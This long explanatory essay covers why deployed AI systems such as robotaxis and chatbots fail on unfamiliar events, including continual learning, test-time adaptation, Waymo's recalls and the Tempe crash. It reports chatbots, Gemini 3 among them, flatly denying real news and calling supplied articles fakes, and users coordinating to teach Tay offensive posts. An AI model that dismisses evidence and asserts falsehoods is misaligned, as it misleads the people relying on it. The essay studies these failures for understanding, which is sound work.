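In a second experiment, a network learned to recognise 5 classes of picture, then 10, and so on up to 100, while all the old pictures stayed in its training set. At first, its earlier learning helped it do better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and at 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. In another test, a simulated ant-like robot learning to walk under constant conditions improved for about 3 million steps and then deteriorated. After 20 million steps it failed every time.

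In these networks, many units had stopped responding to almost any input, and others had become near-copies of one another. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, replaces a few of the least useful units with fresh ones during training. They measure a unit's usefulness by a running average of the size of its output times the total size of its outgoing weights. A fresh unit starts with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so it doesn't affect the predictions until training changes its outgoing weights. In the second experiment, replacing one unit in the 512-unit final layer about every 200 updates eliminated the loss of plasticity. A simpler method, penalizing large weights, also preserved plasticity in the ImageNet tasks.

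Prakash, He and colleagues later looked for the cause. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* reports that before a network fails to learn a new task, its error surface loses most of its meaningful curvature. The error surface describes how the error changes as the weights change. Once it is nearly flat in most directions, training gets too little information about which way to move the weights.

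Loss of plasticity therefore seems to be curable, at least in networks of this size. Dohare and colleagues could not run such a study on large language models because of the cost. They also note that the loss may not occur over a small number of tasks. Loss of plasticity would matter to a company that wanted one network to keep learning for years, but it does not explain why a robotaxi learns nothing from one tow truck.

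### Adapting without the right answers

Some methods avoid the missing answers by training on the model's own predictions while it is in use. This is *test-time adaptation*. In the best-known version, by Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, the model adjusts itself to become more confident. It measures confidence by the entropy of its predictions,

H = −Σ p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the probability it gives to class c. A prediction of 70% cat and 30% dog has an entropy of 0.88 bits, and one of 90% and 10% has 0.47 bits.

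For each batch of new inputs, Tent takes three steps.

1. Many networks rescale the numbers inside them by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, both saved from training. Tent discards the saved values and calculates new ones from the current batch.
2. The network then multiplies each rescaled number by a weight γ, adds a weight β and goes on to make its predictions. Tent calculates their average entropy.
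3. It works out how that average would change if each γ and β changed slightly, and moves them in the direction that lowers it. The new values apply from the next batch.

These adjustable weights make up less than 1% of the network, and the rest stay frozen. The method relies on confident predictions being right more often, which Wang and colleagues checked on distorted pictures. If most of the leading guesses are correct, strengthening them makes the network's internal features fit the new conditions better, and some of the wrong guesses change too.

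On heavily distorted CIFAR-10 pictures, Tent cut the error rate from 40.8% to 14.3%. The first step alone cut it to 17.3%. On distorted ImageNet pictures, the error rate was 49.9% with the first step alone and 44.0% with the full method. But when Tent adapted a network trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, the error rate rose from 71.3% to 79.8%. Most of the network's guesses were already wrong, and Tent strengthened them.

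Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, show how entropy minimization can make a network's errors worse. A change in conditions may push some cases of one class across the border into another, so that the network predicts the second class too often. Lowering the entropy moves these cases further onto the wrong side and pulls similar cases after them, so the imbalance grows with each update. Eventually, the network may give every input the same label.

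The researchers trained a network on tissue images from one hospital and adapted it to images from two others. They also adapted an ImageNet network to pictures with heavy artificial fog. The table gives the share of inputs that each network assigned to one class.

| Test | Class | True share | Predicted before adapting | Predicted after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | Tumour | 50.2% | 37.2% | 47.6% |
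| Hospital 5 | Tumour | 50.4% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Heavy fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

The same procedure brought the predicted share of tumours close to the truth at one hospital and made the network miss every tumour at another. A doctor could not have used the network's confidence to distinguish these outcomes, because entropy minimization is designed to raise confidence in both cases. A novelty detector based on softmax confidence would become less likely to flag a problem as the network collapsed.

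*ZeroSiam* (2025) points out that a network can also lower its entropy without learning anything, by scaling up all its scores. For example, doubling two class scores from 2 and 0 to 4 and 0 raises the confidence from 88% to 98% without changing the label.

Researchers have proposed several safeguards. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) describes a method that learns only from inputs on which the model is fairly confident. *CAMA* (2026) rewards both confident predictions on single images and variety in the predictions across the batch. Nielen and colleagues give each input a weight of 1/(K × p̂), where K is the number of classes and p̂ is the share of recent predictions that went to the input's predicted class. At Hospital 5, where 15% of predictions were tumour and 85% were normal, a predicted tumour would count 3.3 times and a predicted normal image 0.59 times. The weighting prevented collapse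 in their tests, but it treats the classes as equally common, so it might cause trouble where a disease is truly rare.

Adaptation can avoid collapse even without these safeguards. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) compared three methods on distorted CIFAR-10 pictures, and none collapsed over 256 batches without a reset. Tent gave the largest average benefit. So the method is useful for mild, lasting changes such as a new scanner or a dirty lens. It can do little about a single strange event, because it needs batches of similar inputs. It also can't add a missing category, so a classifier for cats and dogs that adapts to foxes will only label them as cats or dogs with more confidence.

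### Why makers lock their models

Even if engineers solved all these problems, makers would still have good reasons to keep the weights fixed. A test result applies to only one set of weights. If each of 1,000 taxis learned from its own trips, the company would soon be running 1,000 different programs, none of them tested. Retesting each program only on the new case would not be enough, because an update that fixes one case can break another, as in the two-weight example. Regulators also limit how far a medical device may update itself.

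Users can also teach a system badly. On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to learn from conversations. Within a day, users had got it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The company blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a weakness in the program. Tay would repeat a message on request, and some of the worst posts were plain repetition, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from learning. Either way, Microsoft had let strangers influence what Tay posted with too little checking.

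People who wanted robotaxis to give way to them could do the same on the road, braking in front of the cars until the cars learned to hang back. A car would have difficulty telling this from a real change in local driving habits.

Lehman and colleagues describe a drawback of locking. Developers usually train and score one agent at a time but release many identical copies. If hundreds of driverless cars meet the same rare weather on the same day, they may all fail together. Frozen copies will also keep failing until someone changes them. As a compromise, the maker usually collects the failures, writes or trains an update, tests it and sends it to every copy. The learning then happens at the company rather than in the car, and its pace depends on the engineers and reviewers.

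Dohare and colleagues give only technical reasons for freezing weights, and for a long time those were sufficient. As methods for continual learning improve, the more important reason will probably be that the changed weights have not been tested. A maker could allow some learning, for example by letting a system adjust a few weights within limits and restoring the tested version when its performance drops. But somebody has to measure that performance, which again requires knowing the right answers.

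### How language models adapt with frozen weights

A language model's output depends on its weights and on all the text in its input. If a user explains the rules of an invented card game, the model can play by them for the rest of the conversation. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. It works from one example and needs no training procedure, but it doesn't change the weights, so what the model learned doesn't carry over to the next user's conversation.

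Developers can make the effect last by saving notes and inserting them into later conversations, and they can give the model a search tool for recent information. Stored notes may partly explain why GPT-5.6 Sol did so much better on the ARC-AGI-3 games when a framework let it save what it had learned.

Without such help, a model may reject news from after its training date. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described an early test of Google's Gemini 3, whose training data apparently ended in 2024. The model would not accept that the year was 2025, and when Karpathy showed it recent news articles, it called them fakes. He had forgotten to switch on the search tool. Once he switched it on, the model found the same news and accepted the date.

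On 3 January 2026, American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. That morning, *Wired* asked the free versions of several chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him (*The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, 2026). ChatGPT replied that neither event had happened. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at first gave a similar answer, citing the end of its training data, but then ran a search and described the operation from news reports. Gemini 3 confirmed both events straight away, with sources.

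The mistake in both cases was to treat the absence of an event from the training data as evidence that it had not happened. A model that answered "I have no information after this date" would have had the same gap in its training data without giving a false answer. Karpathy's test also shows that supplying the facts is not always enough. The articles were already in the conversation, but the model rejected them because they conflicted with its training data.

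Search helps only if the model uses it, and people rarely ask a model to check events they already know about. Search also brings back some of the risk that Tay exposed, because anyone can publish a false page for a model to find. This damage is easier to undo than the damage from a bad update, since deleting a false note or closing a conversation removes the false text and leaves the tested weights. But how a model uses new text depends on habits it acquired in training, which stay fixed.

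### The Knightian argument

Lehman and colleagues trace the problem further back, to the mathematics that researchers use to define learning. They use the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between *risk*, where people can put probabilities on the possible outcomes, and *uncertainty*, where they cannot. For instance, nobody could have given a probability for the invention of the wheel before it happened, because describing it would have meant inventing it.

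The argument concentrates on reinforcement learning. There, an agent learns to maximise the expected value of

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …,

where each R is a reward and γ, here a discount factor rather than Tent's adjustable weight, is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count less. With γ = 0.99, a disaster 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% as much as an immediate one. The standard theory also assumes that the agent will work in the same environment it trained in, and that this environment will not change. An event that never occurs there has no effect on the sum, however terrible it would be.

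Training can therefore make an agent more fragile. Lehman and colleagues mention an aeroplane that carries just enough fuel to reach its destination, which is slightly cheaper on a normal day. If no training flight had to divert, the agent with the best score would carry no spare fuel, and further training would only make it leave the spare fuel behind more consistently.

Lehman and colleagues argue that the usual extensions of the theory have the same limitation. In *meta-learning*, a system practises on many tasks so that it can pick up new ones quickly. But a researcher chooses the range of tasks, and the system can do well by working out which familiar kind of task it is facing. Continual learning research, in their view, has concentrated on forgetting rather than novelty. Mundt and colleagues similarly complained in 2020 that researchers still tested continual learning as if a system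 would meet only the kinds of data it trained on. A novelty detector is not enough either, because the right response depends on the situation. For example, it is wise to leave an unknown mushroom alone even if it resembles several edible ones.

Lehman and colleagues point to evolution as evidence that greater robustness is possible. Zebra mussels travelled from Europe to the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s and spread rapidly in waters very different from those they had evolved in. Evolution keeps producing varied organisms, and those that cannot cope with later events die out, without any calculation of probabilities. Lehman and colleagues call this "diversify-and-filter" and contrast it with the usual practice in machine learning, which is to anticipate problems, train one system on them and release it.

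*Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski, 2024) had earlier proposed testing for the missing ability by changing a game's rules without warning, so that a chess rook might start to move like a bishop. In the hardest version, an agent trained on chess and its variants would have to play poker or backgammon after seeing only five to ten demonstration games. ARC-AGI-3 tests something similar.

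Some economists reject Knight's distinction altogether. Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Lehman and colleagues answer that a caveman had no basis for estimating when someone would invent the graphics processor. Their answer is convincing for events nobody can yet conceive of, but few of the surprises in this field were inconceivable beforehand. For example, everyone at Waymo could have conceived of a badly towed truck.

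A stronger reply is that the assumptions behind a training method limit what researchers can prove about a system but may not limit what it can do. GraphCast's training included no assumption about record rainfall in Dubai, but the model predicted it by drawing on similar storms elsewhere. In-context learning arose in language models whose weights would stay fixed after release. If the training data is broad enough, many events that surprise the designers will resemble something in it. Lehman and colleagues accept much of this: they grant that broad data covers a great deal of everyday behaviour, exempt in-context learning from part of their criticism and call the failures of current models a moving target. But they doubt that scale or reasoning will close the gap completely, and no experiment has yet settled the question.

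The comparison also overstates how well evolution handles surprises. People noticed the success of zebra mussels because the mussels clogged water pipes, while species that died on arrival attracted no attention. Trilobites, another of Lehman and colleagues' examples, flourished for over 200 million years and then died out. Life as a whole survives surprises well, but it does so by losing most of its species. A taxi company can't put a variety of driving programs on public roads and keep the ones that don't crash. It could do this in a simulator, but someone would have to think of the surprises to include.

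## What happened when robotaxis met closed freeways, floods and school buses?

Waymo's recall filings show how the company repairs cars that do not learn from their own mistakes. Between December 2025 and November 2026, it filed five recalls with NHTSA, one each for school buses, flooded roads and police hand signals, and two for closed freeways. Waymo dated the main events and repairs, so outsiders can check whether a fault came back. The explanations are Waymo's own, and on the school-bus, flood and first freeway forms it left the cause field blank and gave its explanation under other headings.

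### School buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and wait until it has finished loading or unloading. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on while the stop arm was still out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo identified this as the first known case of a new fault. It linked 12 traffic citations, dated from 25 September to 14 November, to the same fault and reported no collisions.

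Two parts of the software had interacted badly. One keeps the car out of the way of priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses, and the other predicts what other road users intend to do. Waymo changed the prediction method in a release of 20 August 2025, which it deployed broadly in mid-September. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to get out of the way.

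The rule about priority vehicles predated the August release, and Waymo stated that the rule had not caused this behaviour before then. In an example with invented numbers, a car moves aside whenever it estimates more than a 50% chance that it is blocking a bus. If the old predictor estimated a 30% chance in a typical school-bus stop and the new one estimates 60%, the same rule now sends the car past the bus. The new predictor could still be more accurate on average, so a test of its predictions alone might not reveal the problem.

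Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing stopped school buses. On 30 October, an internal committee decided to correct it with a hotfix, an update outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed the hotfix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, finishing 56 days after the first known event. The update stopped the software from ranking the need to get out of the way above the need to stay still for a school bus. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers in this situation.

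The public school district in Austin, Texas, disagreed in a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). Its lawyers counted 19 times that Waymo's cars had illegally passed school buses since the start of the school year. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district in writing that software updates were in place. In one of the five, the car passed the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the roads for about four hours every morning and four every afternoon.

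Those five violations are better evidence that Waymo's assurance was premature than that the repair failed. The rollout only began on 5 November, so a car in Austin could have been running the old software for up to 12 days after the assurance. The body of the letter doesn't date the violations or identify the software involved. It mentions three that the district had learned of since 18 November, but they may have happened earlier.

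Later evidence against the repair is stronger. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, after a media report about a Waymo car in Georgia, and in December it asked the company for details of similar incidents (*Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025)). In November 2026, it replaced that investigation with a *recall query*, which examines whether a repair was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had updated every car, so an unfinished rollout can't explain them.

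The repair may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them happened after it, because the period after it was probably much longer. Suppose there were 10 incidents a month for two months before the repair and 3 a month for eight school months after it. That would make 20 incidents before and 24 after, even though the monthly rate fell by 70%. NHTSA has not published the total, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real numbers.

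The later incidents may also have other causes. In one, on 12 January 2026, a remote human adviser gave the car a wrong answer. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), Waymo says it has had no citations since March. That is encouraging, but a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited, as the first known car did on 22 September. NHTSA's query is still open.

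### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed but drove in. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo said that on faster roads its cars might slow for such water without stopping, and that a car could lose control as a result. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

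Waymo's first repair, made the same day, was to narrow the cars' operating domain. It used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. A restriction like this is quick to apply and needs no retraining, but it works only if somebody predicts where the water will be. Because the repair did not change how the cars responded to water, a car that met an unexpected flood on a permitted road might still drive into it.

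The company was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May. NHTSA marked the remedy as "not supplied" in its reply and required an amended report.

Earlier that month, on 4 April, another empty Waymo car had to be pulled out of high water, according to Traffic Technology Today. Waymo did not list that event in its chronology, and it is unclear from the report whether the car had detected the water. If the car had detected it, Waymo could have imposed the restrictions 16 days sooner.

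### Closed freeways in April and May

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo listed 13 cases of its cars driving into construction zones in April and May 2026. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks.

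A couple told a local television station that they were riding in a Waymo car when it entered a construction zone. The Washington Times (2026) quotes one of them, Mr Slade, as saying that the car reached 70 mph in the construction lane, with trucks and police around, and that "no one was picking up" when they called for help. The car eventually left the freeway and stopped in a residential neighbourhood.

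After the Phoenix entries, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added measures to make the cars more aware of closures. Those measures did not prevent the Bay Area entries, though the cars there failed to respond to cones, not to ramp signs as in Phoenix. Waymo then restricted freeway driving again until it could find and address the causes.

Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. It did not name those hazards or say how many entries each cause explained. A coned-off lane often has less traffic than the lanes beside it, so software that prioritises avoiding other vehicles may treat the closed lane as a safe place to go.

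The remedy addressed both causes. New software recognised freeway construction zones better, ranked them above other freeway hazards and slowed the car whenever it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also improved how it identified planned closures in advance and made its remote staff better able to help a car that had entered one. It began installing the software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

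### The entries in autumn and California's ban

The cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the next freeway recall, 26E086, lists eight entries between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo had issued another update on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. The three cars on 9 November drove into lanes that construction crews had closed with cones.

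These 11 entries took place over 40 days, compared with 13 over 38 days in spring. The similar rates are only rough evidence that the cars did not improve. Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period and had a larger fleet by autumn, so its cars may have driven many more freeway miles in autumn. The number of entries per closure encountered would be a fair measure, but Waymo has not published it. The autumn recall also includes the company's sixth-generation driving system, while the June recall covered only the fifth, so some of the later entries may have involved cars outside the June recall.

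The count also overstates the number of separate software mistakes. All 13 spring entries happened on three days, because identical cars kept meeting the same closures or similar ones nearby, just as two cars had met the same towed pickup in 2023. One weakness can cause seven dangerous entries in a day, and a month without any may mean only that no car met an arrangement of cones that the software mishandles.

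California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November and announced the order on 17 November. The order covers both paid service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) quotes a DMV spokesperson who called the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering active construction zones. The DMV said this had happened despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the events of 18 May.

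The DMV cited two recent incidents. In one, three cars entered roadworks on Highway 101 near Burlingame, apparently the three entries of 9 November. In the other, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles during a *traffic break*, in which police drive slowly from side to side across all the lanes to hold back traffic behind them. Rivers reports that the car briefly went onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

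To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations (ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026)). The company replied that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and it paused freeway driving in its other markets too. On 19 November, it filed recall 26E086, covering 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November, its cars were still off the freeways and the company was still working on the remedy.

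### Police hand signals

Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November, over how its cars behave at intersections where a person directs traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. The Chinese news outlet Jiemian, in *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车* (2026), describes the defect as a car stopping for a hand signal but not staying stopped.

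If a police officer signals a car to stop and a passing truck then hides the officer, the car must keep the instruction in memory and wait for a new one. Software that relies only on what its sensors currently detect would lose the instruction when the officer was hidden. Waymo has not confirmed that its software failed in this way, but the explanation fits both accounts of the defect.

Waymo completed this repair before the recall began. Jiemian reports that the recall covers software older than an update of 17 September, and Claims Journal reports that Waymo finished the update on 6 November. If both dates refer to the same software, the rollout took about seven weeks, compared with 12 days for the school-bus hotfix. No public evidence yet shows whether the repair has worked.

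### Which of these events were new to the software?

The word "unexpected" fits some of these failures much better than others, though news coverage tends to apply it to all of them. For example, Hogan (2026), in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, writes that the cars are good in normal conditions and have trouble "when something unexpected pops up". The table sorts the failures by kind and by whether the event lay outside the training distribution.

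| Event | Kind of failure | Outside the training distribution? |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, September to November 2025 | Regression that exposed a wrong priority | No |
| School buses, after the repair | Under investigation | Very unlikely |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Foreseeable event handled badly after detection | Undecided |
| Closed ramps in Phoenix, April 2026 | Failure to recognise the closure | Undecided |
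| Coned-off lanes, May 2026 | Wrong priority, failed recognition or both | Undecided |
| Closed lanes, October and November 2026 | Probably failed recognition, at least in part | Undecided |
| Officer hidden from view | Familiar event with an unusual turn | Undecided |
| Police traffic break | Possibly a new event | Undecided |

The school-bus case is the clearest, because buses stop for children every school day and, by Waymo's account, this fault did not appear until a particular release. The scenes were the same before and after the release, so the software change must explain the change in behaviour. The cars also slowed or stopped at first, which means the software had recognised that the bus required it. A novelty detector would probably not have helped, because there was nothing unusual to detect.

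Perception also worked in the flood, but the car slowed down when it should have stopped, and Waymo has not explained why. Driving slowly is reasonable in shallow water, and logs from ordinary driving must contain far more puddles than floods, so a learned component could have picked up the habit from them. An engineer could just as easily have written a rule that was too permissive. If the habit was learned, deep water on a fast road was a gap in the training data, but if an engineer wrote the rule, the failure had nothing to do with training.

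The evidence is mixed on whether the freeway closures were new to Waymo's software. Construction zones were not new to the company, since its researchers had found complicated ones in its driving logs. But it had offered freeway rides for only five months when the first entries happened, and it may have had few examples of a closed ramp or a coned-off lane at freeway speed. Wilkins quotes the November filing as describing cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. The June remedy had already set the software to rank construction zones above other hazards, but the software can't apply that ranking to a zone it doesn't recognise. The autumn entries would be expected if the June remedy had fixed the priorities but left some of the recognition problem unsolved.

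The traffic break is the best candidate for a truly unfamiliar event. Hogan recalls never having heard of the manoeuvre before moving to California, and being confused by it the first time. But a general understanding of what police cars with flashing lights are usually doing was enough for Hogan to know to slow down and stay behind the one swerving ahead. Even this case isn't certain, because traffic breaks are fairly common on California freeways and Waymo may have recorded some.

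No case in the table is a proven example of an event outside the training distribution, because the recall forms don't require companies to report what the training data contained. In the cases where the cause is clearest, the software detected the bus or the water and then did the wrong thing. More varied training data might not have prevented either failure.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's defence is that its cars crash far less often than human drivers do. In December 2025, the company said it had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, which is a reduction of about 92%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). Rivers cites a more recent company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over the same distance.

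Both figures come from Waymo, which compares its cars with what it calls statistically comparable human benchmarks. The comparison is fair only if the human miles were driven in similar conditions. City streets have more crashes per mile than empty highways, so comparing a city taxi with a national average would understate the taxi's safety. People also leave many minor crashes unreported, which makes human drivers look safer than they are.

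Other choices can favour Waymo. When the company keeps its cars off roads that may flood, people still drive there, so the hardest miles count only in the human record. Suppose human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles in good weather and 6 in storms, and do a tenth of their driving in storms. Their average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4. An equally safe robotaxi that stays parked in storms would average 2, or 17% fewer. That difference matters, but it could not alone produce a gap of 92% or 95%. Even if Waymo's estimates are somewhat generous, its cars are probably much safer than human drivers on the roads where they operate.

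Cars with that advantage can still fail seriously in rare situations, just as an AI weather model can be very accurate on average and still miss the strongest storms. If a car drives past a school bus or into roadworks without hitting anything, the crash count doesn't include it. Waymo argued in the school-bus filing that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. The lack of collisions gives this some support, and Hogan similarly doubts that the car in the traffic break would have done much harm.

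Waymo reported no collisions in the 11 autumn entries into closed lanes, but 11 is too few to be very reassuring. If each entry had carried an independent 24% chance of a collision, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none. The record therefore rules out only a very high risk per entry. Workers in a closed lane also rely on the closure to keep traffic out, and may not be watching for a car. The hand-signal recall, by contrast, did follow a collision. Federal investigators are also examining a January 2026 case in which a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California.

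Waymo's second advantage over human drivers is that it can apply one repair to every car, whereas a person who learns not to pass a school bus improves only their own driving. Waymo put its school-bus update on 3,067 vehicles in 12 days, its June freeway software on the whole driverless fleet in about two weeks, and its flood restrictions on 3,791 vehicles in one day. It also found the school-bus fault partly because it monitors the whole fleet and saw the rate of such events rising.

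But a mistake spreads just as easily. Waymo's August 2025 software release led cars that had been waiting correctly for school buses to drive past them, and the company had deployed it broadly by the time anyone noticed the first case.

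## Can a human operator take over when the system is lost?

A *fallback* is what a system does when it cannot continue safely, such as stopping or asking a person. Many developers rely on people as the fallback for cases their software cannot handle. How well this works depends on how long the person has to respond, what they were doing beforehand and what they can see.

### Watching, answering and reviewing

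People usually oversee an AI system in one of three ways. A safety driver in a test car watches the road continuously and takes the wheel if the software goes wrong. In *remote assistance*, a driverless car sends a question to a person elsewhere, who advises it but does not steer. A reviewer looks at the system's decisions afterwards, as the hospital committee in Michigan did before it switched off the sepsis alerts.

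| Role | Time available | Attention needed | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | Often a few seconds | Constant, even when nothing happens | A live view and some idea of what the system will do next |
| Answering calls | As long as the system can safely wait | Brief, but someone must be free | The scene, its recent history and a clear question |
| Reviewing | Hours to months | Regular | Complete records and, if possible, the right answers |

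A person who is watching can catch a mistake that the software has missed. Remote assistance lacks this advantage because the car's software must detect a problem before it requests help, and novelty detectors are unreliable. If the software mistakes a closed lane for an open one, it will not send a request. A reviewer sees an accident only after it has happened, and so can only help prevent later ones.

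### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why people struggle to supervise machines. Her examples came mainly from industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator the rest, which tend to be those too difficult or unusual to program. The operator then has to do the hardest part of the job with less practice than before.

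An operator's skills and knowledge of how the plant behaves both fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long time watching automatic controls, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner, and will probably have to take over when something is already wrong. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack that practice.

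Operators also need time to understand the current situation. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over at once has little information to act on.

Constant watching would help, but people can't keep it up. Bainbridge cited experiments by Norman Mackworth in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happened. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't keep them attentive, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

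She recommended that operators practice on simulators and control the system manually for a short period in every shift. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she also recommended teaching general strategies rather than fixed responses. She suggested that the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the most spending on training. She held that the response must be automatic when a failure allows only seconds to act, and that nobody should build the system if an automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

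### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one safety operator behind the wheel. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

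Uber's software had no provision for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. It labelled the pedestrian at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, usually one that was standing still. It did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

The software then delayed braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay to let the software check for a false alarm or the operator take over, but the software gave the operator no warning during it. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second. The software still could not avoid a collision within its braking limit, and Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to reduce the speed of an impact. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at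 39 mph. Braking at the software's limit from the start of the emergency would have cut that speed to about 17 mph, by a simple calculation that ignores the time brakes take to engage.

The car, a Volvo, also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled both whenever its software was driving. The Volvo's radars could interfere with Uber's, and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its braking system avoided a collision in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three.

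That left the operator to intervene, but her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash. Prosecutors later charged her and not Uber, but the company had made her job harder. Until the autumn of 2017 it had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. It then gave one person both jobs. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely checked the recordings, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in under a year.

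A pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk was easy to foresee. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to expect such crossings. The engineers limited automatic braking because they were counting on the operator to step in, but the operator was behaving as if the software could cope.

### How quickly people can take over

The NTSB calls the operator's distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people monitor an automatic system less carefully than they should. It cites research showing that people detect failures less well when failures are rare, so making a system more reliable can make people worse at supervising it. In a 1993 experiment it cites, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh gave volunteers two manual tasks in a simple flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engines. The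 volunteers missed far more of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. They did not have this trouble when monitoring was their only task, which is a reason not to combine two jobs, as Uber did.

Taking over also takes time. In a 2013 simulator experiment, Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning to take over before they reached an obstacle. Drivers given five seconds reacted sooner but drove worse, braking more and checking their surroundings less. A 2019 review of 129 studies by Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues found that drivers responded more slowly if they had been using a handheld device and faster if they had already taken over earlier in the same experiment.

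According to records of the Tempe crash, the software warned the operator about 19 minutes before impact that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later, although her phone was already streaming a show. An alert can therefore get even a distracted operator to take over if it comes early enough. After the crash, Uber returned to two people per car, kept Volvo's safety systems on and installed a camera that alerts operators who look away from the road for several seconds.

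### A wrong answer in Austin

Remote assistance doesn't require an operator to watch the car constantly. A car that has already stopped can usually wait for the operator's answer, though that answer may be wrong.

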